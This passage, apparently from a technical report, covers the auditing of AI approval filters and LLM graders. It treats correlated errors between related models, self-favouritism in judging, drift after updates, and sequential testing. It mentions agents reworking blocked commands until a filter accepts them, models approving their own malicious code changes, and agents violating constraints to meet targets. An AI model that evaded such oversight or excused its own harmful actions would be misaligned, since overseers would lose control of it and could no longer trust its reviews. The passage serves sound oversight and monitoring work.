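The people's labels add up to 13 and the grader's to 30, so the average difference is −1.7 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 3.0 − 1.7 = 1.3%. If the grader had flagged 3.3% of the whole log but still 3.0% of the sample, the estimate would be 1.6%, because the sample would seem to contain slightly too few suspicious approvals.

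The correction works whatever causes the grader's errors, even when the filter makes the same errors, as long as the human labels are right. Because people label a random sample of the same log, the grader's average error in that sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error across the whole log. A poor grader's errors vary more from one decision to the next, which widens the interval.

The interval can even become wider than one based on the human labels alone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refinement called PPI++ that gives the grader a weight, λ:

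estimate = share harmful in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the log − share flagged in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the previous formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. In the example, the interval is narrowest when λ is about 0.33.

| Use of the 1,000 human labels | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, no grader | 1.3% | ±0.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 1.3% | ±1.2 points |
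| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.3% | ±0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.33 | 1.3% | ±0.6 points |

Two of the three methods do worse than ignoring the grader. The best one matches the precision of about 1,330 human labels, so grading 100,000 approvals saves labeling only 330 by hand. A better grader would help much more. If it made only one false alarm and one miss in the sample, the margin with λ = 1 would be roughly ±0.3 points.

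The margin in the second row comes from a formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The standard error is

√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate among n graded decisions, t is the corrected true rate, q₀ and q₁ are the specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful decisions with human labels. Nearly 90% of the variance in the example comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity, which grading more decisions wouldn't reduce.

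Lee and colleagues also work out when this correction is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, it has to be about 85% accurate when half of all cases are positive. By the same formula, it has to be 98.8% accurate when 1.3% of cases are positive and 99.9% accurate when 0.1% are. As a rough rule for rare harms, the grader's error rate has to be lower than the rate it measures. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though a small model passed on an easier benchmark.

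People have to keep labeling even if the grader is very good. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for the ranking of models, since even a highly accurate grader can't reproduce every human judgment. But the auditor can sample suspicious decisions more heavily for labeling, then weight each difference by the inverse of the decision's selection probability. Gao and colleagues describe how Pinterest's system records that probability with each item, which makes the weighting possible later.

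### The Soei audit

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, use labels in a simpler way in a small published audit of 45 coding-agent sessions from Khan's own work at Intel. They wanted to know how often an agent edited code and then handed control back without any check after the last edit, such as running a test or the changed program. The grader was a set of written rules rather than an AI model, but the same method would work for either.

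The rules sorted 893 code-editing episodes into "verified" and "unverified". Khan drew 30 random episodes with a given label, read the actions after the last edit and decided whether the label was right.

| Version of the rules | Episodes labeled "unverified" | "Unverified" labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 20 of 30 |
| 2 | 27.4% | not audited |
| 3 | 27.4% | 22 of 30 |
| 4 | 25.1% | 25 of 30 |

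Khan revised the rules after auditing versions 1 and 3. Version 1 had missed build commands and short import checks, and version 3 had missed checks in a web browser. Khan drew new episodes for each audit so that cases that had already shaped the rules didn't inflate the last result. For version 4, he also audited 30 "verified" episodes and confirmed 29.

The final estimate adds the correct "unverified" labels to the wrong "verified" ones:

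0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 = 23.4%

Khan and Kumar K S give an interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. It extends much further upwards because the one wrong "verified" label represents about 22 episodes, and one error in 30 is compatible with an error rate as high as 17%.

The formula treats the grader's two labels as strata and estimates the share of unverified episodes in each, rather than using the grader's sensitivity and specificity. It therefore applies only to the log from which Khan drew the samples. Stratifying this way is probably the best use of a grader for rare harms. In the example with 100,000 approvals, people could label 200 flagged approvals and 800 cleared ones instead of a simple random sample of 1,000. The margin would shrink from ±0.7 points to about ±0.4, which would otherwise take a simple random sample of nearly 2,800.

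The Soei audit's main weakness is that Khan reviewed his own sessions alone. Each batch also contained only one label, and mixing the labels would have hidden the rules' verdicts better. Reading the raw actions still exposed mistakes that the totals couldn't, such as the rules counting copying a file to a server as running it.

### How accurately do models judge agent transcripts?

On test transcripts, models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, pairs of annotators agreed on 80.0% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 matched individual annotators in 78.1% of comparisons. When both annotators agreed, it matched their label 85.2% of the time. In *DailySafe* (2026), a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 everyday conversations (89.7%). For comparison, pairs of annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile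 Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had succeeded.

Agreement rates like these are a poor guide to how a grader would perform when harm is rare. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models judge 1,000 synthetic agent transcripts, about half of them unsafe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, with human labels on two sets of 855 judgments. The sensitivities and specificities below come from the two papers' published results, and the last column applies them to a log in which 1% of decisions are harmful.

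| Grader and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that would be right at 1% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, *ATBench* | 87% | 60% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, *ATBench* | 71% | 82% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, first set | 95% | 95% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, second set | 99% | 83% | 6% |

Graders would probably do better on ordinary traffic than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so many of their safe transcripts look suspicious. Newer models may also do better. Still, detecting rare harms requires a specificity of 99% or more. To reach that, a grader at 60% would have to cut its false positives at least 40-fold, and one at 95% at least fivefold.

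The two rows for Claude Sonnet 3.5 show that specificity can vary widely within one study. Accuracy also depends on how concrete the question is. In *iPrefBench* (2026), where graders checked specific criteria such as whether a phone agent had completed a requested action, a model agreed with people on 97.0% of 100 tasks, with a kappa of 0.94. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 across qualities such as an agent's planning and choice of tools. The range was widest in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), where Gemini 3 Flash looked for boundary violations by coding agents. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for reading files but close to zero for two other kinds of violation, partly because violations were rare.

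Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised many false alarms and missed almost nothing, but the grader in *iOSWorld* (2026) erred in both directions. It disagreed with people on 148 criteria and was too lenient on 79 of them and too strict on 69. Those errors nearly cancel out in an overall rate, but they would still mislead anyone who looked up one of those cases.

Long records are a more consistent problem. The disagreements in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* were concentrated in runs with very long logs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites, without rerunning it, an earlier analysis in which three model judges recognised 84–88% of web agents' successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18–48% in the longest third. Length may not be the only cause, since long tasks also tend to be harder. In Zhang and colleagues' food-ordering study, the grader caught faults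 within a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, far more reliably than faults that depended on earlier messages. A filter's worst misses may be of the second kind, as when a user withdraws permission for an action and the agent takes it anyway twenty steps later.

Some published agreement rates are also too high. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counts every case that a person marked "ambiguous" as agreement with the grader. The *DailySafe* team settled its labels by inspecting disagreements, which can turn a disagreement into a match but doesn't correct shared mistakes.

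### When corrections fail

A correction can go badly wrong if the auditor measured the grader's accuracy on other data. Suppose specificity was 98% on short test transcripts but is 97% on the longer ones in the log. If 1.3% of the log is harmful, the corrected estimate will be about 2.6%, twice the true rate. Ameur and colleagues give the general formula:

bias = [t × (actual − assumed sensitivity) + (1 − t) × (assumed − actual specificity)] ÷ (assumed sensitivity + assumed specificity − 1)

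When the true rate t is small, nearly all the bias comes from specificity. In a simulated comparison of four agents, using the same accuracy figures for all four produced 95% intervals that contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. Using random human labels for each agent raised this to about 94%.

Comparisons are especially easy to get wrong. Fiedler had models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on the first model's answers and 1.38 on the second's (guessing would give 1). Correcting both models' scores with the same accuracy figures could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An auditor who compares a filter's approvals before and after an update runs the same risk, because the agent's transcripts may have changed too.

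Lee and colleagues defend reusing a grader's accuracy figures on a new log because their correction remains valid when the harm rate changes. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, fails if the labels come from a log with a different harm rate. But reusing accuracy figures assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both logs, which the evidence on long transcripts makes doubtful. An auditor who draws the human labels at random from the log under audit doesn't need to assume that accuracy or the harm rate is the same across logs.

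Random labels don't help much when there are too few harmful examples. In the earlier sample of 1,000, people found 13 harmful approvals and the grader flagged 10 of them, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 50% to 92%. If only 1 approval in 10,000 were harmful, the sample would probably contain none, and the auditor couldn't estimate the sensitivity. The weighted prediction-powered formula would give 0 ± 0, and the auditor would have to use the rule of three again, which gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Planted cases can supply more harmful examples, but then the auditor is again measuring accuracy on data other than the approvals being audited. And if the pipeline flags nothing, as in the food-ordering study, no formula can recover the true rate from its output.

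Checking the results too often can also mislead. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which someone recalculated the usual 95% interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A wider type of interval, designed for continuous checking, contained the true rate at every check in 99.5%.

If the grader changes in the middle of an audit, the estimated harm rate can change even though neither the agent nor the filter has. For example, if an unannounced update lowers the grader's specificity from 98% to 97%, the estimate under the old correction will double from 1.3% to 2.6% that day. The auditor should fix the grader's exact version and instructions at the start and store them with each verdict. If that version becomes unavailable before the audit is finished, it is safest to regrade the whole log with the new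 version and compare its verdicts with the existing human labels.

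## What if the reviewing model is from the same family as the filter?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run their filters on their own models, and an auditor may find it easiest to grade a filter with another model from the same developer. Such models share much of their training data, methods or base model, so the grader may have the same weaknesses as the filter.

Using the same model family for both can cause two problems. The first is shared errors, where the filter and the grader misjudge the same actions, for example because both accept "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. The second is favouritism, where the grader judges an action more leniently because it, or a related model, took that action. Favouritism can also affect the filter, since it depends on which model the agent runs on.

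The agent, the filter and the grader can easily all come from the same model family. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on ambiguous requests, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the classifier was a Claude model, and Claude Opus labelled the actions.

### How shared errors hide misses

Suppose a filter misses 17% of harmful actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's launch tests, and a grader misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 0.17 × 0.20 = 3.4% of harmful actions get past both. If they are correlated, more do:

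share missed by both = f × g + ρ × √(f(1 − f) × g(1 − g))

Here f and g are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and rises as the two models miss more of the same actions. With ρ = 0.5, the share is 0.034 + 0.5 × 0.150, or about 10.9%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the results would be:

| | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
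| Filter denies | 739 | 91 | 830 |
| Filter allows (miss) | 61 | 109 | 170 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The grader still catches 80% of all harmful actions, but it catches 89% of those the filter denied and only 36% of those the filter allowed, which are the ones the audit is meant to find. An auditor who assumed a sensitivity of 80% would divide 61 by 0.8 and estimate 76 misses instead of 170, too few by a factor of about 2.2. Measuring sensitivity on harmful actions the filter denied, which are the easiest to collect, would lower the estimate further, to about 68.

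| Correlation | Harmful actions that pass both (of 1,000) | Filter's misses that the grader finds | Undercount if the auditor assumes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 80% | none |
| 0.25 | 72 | 58% | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 109 | 36% | 2.2 times |
| 0.75 | 147 | 14% | 5.8 times |

Human labels for a random sample of approvals would also correct this, but when harm is rare, the sample contains too few harmful cases to measure the grader's sensitivity well. Auditors are then tempted to take the sensitivity from a test set instead. Shared errors distort the audit's results most when they do this.

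Shared errors can also hide wrongful denials. Suppose the filter wrongly denies 0.4% of harmless actions and the grader wrongly flags 2%. Of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter denies 40. If the two models' errors were independent, the grader would uphold about one of those denials. If the errors had a correlation of only 0.3, it would uphold about 27, so most of the wrongful denials would look correct.

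### Do related models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. For pairs drawn from 71 models on a set of 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

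A shared developer raised the agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second, after adjusting for the models' accuracy and, on the second set, their architecture and size. These increases are modest, and the baseline was already high. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. In a third test, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

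None of these were permission decisions, and the measure doesn't carry over to permission decisions. A filter can only allow or deny, so if the filter and the grader are both wrong about an action, they must give the same wrong answer. An auditor needs to know how often both are wrong about the same action.

A measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is closer to what an auditor needs. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and it has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

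κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree.

For yes-or-no verdicts, observed agreement is the share of cases that both models get right or both get wrong. In the example with 1,000 harmful actions, that is 739 + 109 = 848, or 84.8%. Expected agreement is 0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 69.8%, so κₚ is 0.150/0.302, or about 0.50. An auditor should calculate κₚ separately for harmful and harmless actions, because the harmless ones would otherwise dominate the result.

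Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version (41% and 51%).

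Either favouritism or shared errors could produce this pattern. A judge model that makes a particular error will mark the same error correct in any model's answer, and models from its own family are more likely to make it. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that their mistakes became more alike as the models improved. If that trend continues, switching to another developer's model will help less and less.

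Two studies measured the correlation between errors directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The last column below applies their correlations to the earlier example, with a filter that misses 17% and a grader that misses 20%.

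| Pairs of models | Correlation of errors | Filter's misses that such a grader would find |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, same family | 0.44 | 41% |
| Kohli, different families | 0.39 | 46% |
| *SynthAVE*, same family | 0.53 | 33% |
| *SynthAVE*, different families | 0.34 | 50% |

The assumed correlation of 0.5 is therefore realistic for related models on these tasks. An unrelated grader would do somewhat better, but still far worse than the 80% an auditor might expect. In Kohli's study, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60).

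Permission decisions may differ from Kohli's items, many of which were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about. The models were wrong about a third of the time. A clear written policy could reduce the overlap between models' errors, while missing information could increase it, because every model without the list of branches would be guessing. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested permission decisions on payments under attack and found that wrong approvals spread among monitors that read the same evidence rather than among monitors from the same model family.

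### Do models favour their own family?

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues traced this self-preference to familiarity, since models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them. Both studies compared pieces of writing, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would approve its own dangerous command.

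Later results are mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. It reviews a study of 20 judges that compared equally good answers and found that eight judges favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them. Another study found that most of strong judges' self-preference on checkable tasks was warranted, because their own answers were right.

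Differences in quality can also distort the comparison between families. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged one another's chat answers in 9,312 comparisons. When bias was measured by how much more each model supported its own family than the others, Qwen looked very biased (16 points) and Yi not at all. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

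To remove this effect, Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's answers received 7.6 points more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges, and Yi's bias was just as large. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Much of it was associated with familiarity, since each word in text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge. This might matter less for a grader that reads only commands than for one that also reads the agent's prose.

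*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety in chatbots, likewise found that judges were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. Neither study asked judges to approve actions.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They tested ten models on code changes and on computer actions, such as forwarding emails. In one test, the models also had to say whether a code change should be approved. Each model judged the same action both in a fresh conversation, where it was presented as something to assess, and right after taking the action itself.

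Models were often more lenient when judging an action they had just taken than when judging the same action in a fresh conversation. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change in which they had followed a malicious instruction planted in the project. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just caused the leak itself.

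Where the action appeared in the conversation affected the rating far more than who was said to have written it. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that the code was its own typically moved the rating by less than half a point out of ten. The effect was also much weaker, or absent, when the code came from another model. The problem therefore mainly affects agents that review their own work in the same session, and a grader that receives the record in a new conversation avoids most of it.

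Claude Code and Codex both use a separate model call to decide whether an action should run. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to make that decision.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested how current models judge records of their own behaviour. The agents worked under pressure to meet a target, such as recruiting 50 patients for a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible. In a May 2026 revision, four models judged each run afterwards, including runs of their own. The table shows the share of runs that each model called an intentional violation.

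| Judge | Own runs, by its own verdict | Own runs, by the other three judges | Difference on own runs | Difference on other models' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8% | 21.2% | −2.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 59.0% | 62.8% | −3.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 43.8% | −5.0 points | −1.5 points |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 judged other models more strictly than their peers did and themselves more leniently, which suggests real favouritism. Gemini was a little lenient towards everyone. Claude's result doesn't show whether it favours itself, because the other judges found no violations in its runs for it to excuse.

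Including the models' verdicts on themselves would have changed the final classification of only 6 of 318 runs. This is partly because the classification used the median of four judges, which limits the influence of any one of them. If Gemini were the only judge of its own runs, the difference would be the full 5 points. The comparison can't reveal violations that all four judges overlooked. Judging a finished run is also a different task from deciding whether to allow the next action.

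Still, favouritism of this size would change a miss rate much less than shared errors could. If a grader excused an extra 5 percentage points of harmful actions, its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 75%. If its misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the filter's, its sensitivity on the harmful actions the filter missed would fall to 36%.

### When a related grader is still worth using

A reviewing model from the same family may still be much better than the filter. A filter has to answer within seconds, so its developer may choose a small model or a short reasoning time. Auto-review used GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, and Trębacz and colleagues say that more powerful models did better in their tests at both detecting risk and working out what the user wanted. An audit can take longer, so an auditor can use the strongest model available.

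A stronger grader can find more of the filter's misses even if its own misses correlate more with the filter's. Suppose a grader related to the filter misses 10% of harmful actions, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the filter's. An unrelated grader misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.34. By the formula above, the related grader finds 57% of the filter's misses, and the unrelated one finds 36%.

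Extra reasoning is less certain to help. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell slightly. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce leniency.

Giving the reviewing model new instructions may not be enough either. When auto mode accepted weak evidence of consent, Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's prompt, but every version it tried did more harm than good. A grader that runs on the same model with a different prompt could easily make the same mistake as the classifier.

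The best reason to use a related grader is that it can have information the filter didn't. In the test by Ji and colleagues, Claude Opus had the list of authorised items, and it labelled 64 actions that the Claude classifier had allowed as harmful. A grader in a real audit won't have such a list, but it may have the server's record of what a command deleted.

Even a grader with no such advantage can help a little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B was right on 66.5% of factual questions when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority. Adding a second model from the same family raised this to 74.0%. A pairing with a model from another family did better on three of the four kinds of misleading prompt, though the best outside model depended on the kind.

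A grader that is no more capable than the filter can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, whatever statistical correction is used. Kohli cites a proof of this limit by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt.

Using an outside grader also creates a privacy risk, because a second developer would receive any secrets in the logs. An auditor could remove the secrets first, but the removed text is sometimes what made an action harmful. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would keep the logs in-house, but it would have to be good enough at grading.

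### Ways to reduce or measure the overlap

Giving the grader more information than the filter had is probably the most useful remedy, because changing the model doesn't supply a missing fact. The grader should receive the full record, including the action's effects if the log contains them. The auditor should hide the filter's reasons as well as its verdict, because a plausible explanation can change a grader's mind without adding evidence.

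Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment with 150 borderline cases. One model defended a decision that the evidence didn't fully support, and another audited it. In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected and then accepted the decision after the first model gave an explanation with no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4%. In 25 cases where the first model couldn't reply, the auditor never wrongly accepted the decision. The experiment doesn't show whether related models persuade each other more easily.

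The auditor can run the same planted harmful actions through the filter and the grader and count how many both miss. With 200 such actions, a filter that misses 17% would miss 34. If the grader found 12 of those 34, or 35%, the 95% interval would be 21% to 52%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject the assumption that the grader finds 80% of the filter's misses.

The result depends on the choice of cases. A mixture of very easy and very hard cases produces a high correlation, because almost any two models will get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. Actions written by people or by another model may not reveal favouritism. Khullar and colleagues measured how well a model's ratings separated working code from faulty code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own code in a fresh conversation, but 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in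 a single response. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on the same code in both formats. Some of the planted cases should therefore be actions that the agent took.

Human reviewers can catch errors that the filter and the grader share by checking cases where the two agree. Checking only the disagreements would miss all of these errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

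An auditor should therefore have people label some of the approvals that the grader cleared, but this takes many labels when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 approvals are harmful and the grader finds 36. The other 64 are among the roughly 98,000 approvals it cleared, or about 1 in 1,500. A random sample of 1,000 cleared approvals would contain no harmful ones about half the time, and the auditor would need to sample about 4,600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Stratifying the sample by risk can reduce this number, but the risk signal used to define the strata should come from outside both models.

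**Graders from several families.** Adding graders helps less than their number suggests. If k graders have an average error correlation of ρ, their majority vote is worth roughly this many independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli's nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.39, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the figure to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 votes, although together they did better than any one of them.

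*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence also produced too many confident conclusions. In samples of 100 comparisons, it gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each comparison counted once.

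To find rare misses, the auditor could send people every approval that any grader flags, instead of relying on a majority vote. This catches more harm but adds false alarms. If three graders each wrongly flag 2% of harmless approvals, people may have to read up to 6% of the log. Using one strong grader from the filter's family and one from another family may be a sensible compromise.

An audit report should give the exact versions of the agent, the filter and the grader, because readers can't judge whether the grader is independent without knowing which model it is.

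Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish their models' answers to individual test questions so that others can measure how similar the models are. Companies can rarely publish individual decisions from real sessions, but for cases with human labels they could release a table of how often the filter and the grader were both right, both wrong, or only one was right (and which one), with harmful and harmless actions counted separately. A table like the one of 1,000 harmful actions near the start of this section would let readers calculate the share of the filter's misses that the grader finds, even if the company otherwise reported only the grader's overall accuracy.

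## When must an audit be repeated, and who should carry it out?

An audit measures the error rates of one version of a filter, applying one set of rules to the actions of particular agents and users. Those rates may stop being accurate when any of these changes, and with coding agents at least one of them changes every few weeks.

The rates can change even if the filter doesn't. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on AI models that grade other models' output, notes that a fixed grader can agree less with people over time because new users or policies change the cases it receives. Auto mode's users are changing now, since Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The company's published safety data cover only Claude Code, and people may ask the other apps for different things.

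Agents can also adapt to denials. Within a session, an agent can rework a blocked command until the filter accepts it. A developer may also train new agents on sessions in which the agent finished its task, and the new agents could learn which forms of an action the filter accepts, even if nobody intended it.

| Change | What the old audit no longer shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New filter model or instructions | Both error rates | Replay known cases before release, then draw a new sample |
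| New agent model | How often harm occurs, and of what kind | Sample the new agent's approvals |
| Changed rules | Which decisions were right | Relabel the known cases under the new rules |
| New users | The wrongful-denial rate, and how clearly users give permission | Sample the new group separately |
| Agents adapting | The miss rate | Follow what agents do after denials |

### What the denial rate can hide

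The denial rate is easy to watch between audits because the filter already records it. A control chart plots such a rate over time, with limits that chance variation should rarely cross. The usual limits are three standard errors on either side of the long-run average:

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

A filter that reviews 10,000 actions a week and normally denies 1% of them should deny between 70 and 130 almost every week. If denials cluster in a few sessions, the limits should be wider. The filter denies exactly 100 actions in each of these three invented weeks.

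| 10,000 reviewed actions | Normal week | After a filter update | After agents find workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, denied | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Harmful, allowed | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Harmless, denied | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Harmless, allowed | 9,890 | 9,870 | 9,860 |
| Denial rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% | 50% |

The update triples the miss rate, but the total number of denials stays the same because the filter makes 20 more wrongful denials and 20 fewer correct ones. In the last column, the filter hasn't changed, but agents have found 30 more harmful actions that it lets through. A chart of overrides wouldn't help either. If users override a tenth of wrongful denials, the three weeks have 6, 8 and 6 overrides, a difference that could easily be chance.

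The charts are still worth keeping because a sudden jump usually means something has changed, but a flat line is no evidence that the miss rate has stayed the same.

Having people regularly review a sample gives better evidence, though it is slow. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a model that checks short texts explaining why a service recommends an item. People review about 300 of these texts each week. The team splits every sample the same way among texts the system served unchanged, revised or dropped, so that weeks can be compared. It also judges the model against how much the human raters disagree with each other, rather than against a fixed pass mark.

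If reviewers in the example checked 300 random approvals a week, they would find an average of 0.3 harmful ones in normal weeks and 0.9 after the update. It could take them months to notice the difference.

### Replaying known cases

An auditor can notice a bad update much sooner by keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers and sending them to every new version of the filter. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the probability that two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

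D = Pr[old verdict ≠ new verdict]

A changed verdict may be an improvement or a new error, so someone has to check each one. In Apollo's held-out test of auto mode, the update fixed many misses but introduced a few new ones. If the old version missed 12% of the attacks, about 7.8% of the verdicts changed, while the miss rate fell by only 4.2 percentage points. A model can also answer the same case differently on two runs, so the auditor should run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

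A fixed set of cases becomes less useful over time, especially if the developer starts tuning the filter to pass it. *RADE* therefore recommends adding a second set of fresh cases. After experiments with hijacked agents, which NIST published, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly concluded that tests have to adapt as systems become resistant to known attacks. Replaying the old cases would expose the faulty update in the example but not the new workarounds, which aren't in the set.

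The old and new versions can also judge the same live actions while only the old version's verdicts take effect. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) uses this method to check that an update changes only what its developer said it would. If the developer announced new rules for force-pushes, for example, changed verdicts on file deletions would be a warning. Counting changed verdicts requires no human labels.

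To find out which version is better, people need to label only the cases where the two disagree, as *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes. When both versions give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't affect the difference between their error rates. The update in the example might change as few as 40 of the 10,000 verdicts. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each could label all 40 in under four hours and discover 20 new misses and 20 new wrongful denials.

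In tests on artificially worsened models, the method detected 651 of 660 cases in which performance had dropped by at least 2 percentage points, with a median of 964 items before the alarm. But its tolerance was 1 point, so a test with that tolerance would probably not flag the update in the example, which raises total errors from 70 to 110 in 10,000, or 0.4 points. For rare harms, the auditor should set a separate and much smaller tolerance for misses.

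### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

An auditor who checks for changes every day will eventually see one that is only chance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of repeating an ordinary 5% significance test on recent data whenever a new result arrives. This repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams that had not changed. In streams that did change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

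A sequential test avoids this problem. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines it as a test whose chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop.

An auditor can build such a test as a series of fair bets. Suppose the filter missed 10% of a large set of planted harmful cases at the last audit, and the auditor replays a few random ones each day. The score starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 2.5, and each catch multiplies it by 5/6. If the miss rate is still 10%, the score doesn't grow on average, because 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the auditor raises an alarm at 20.

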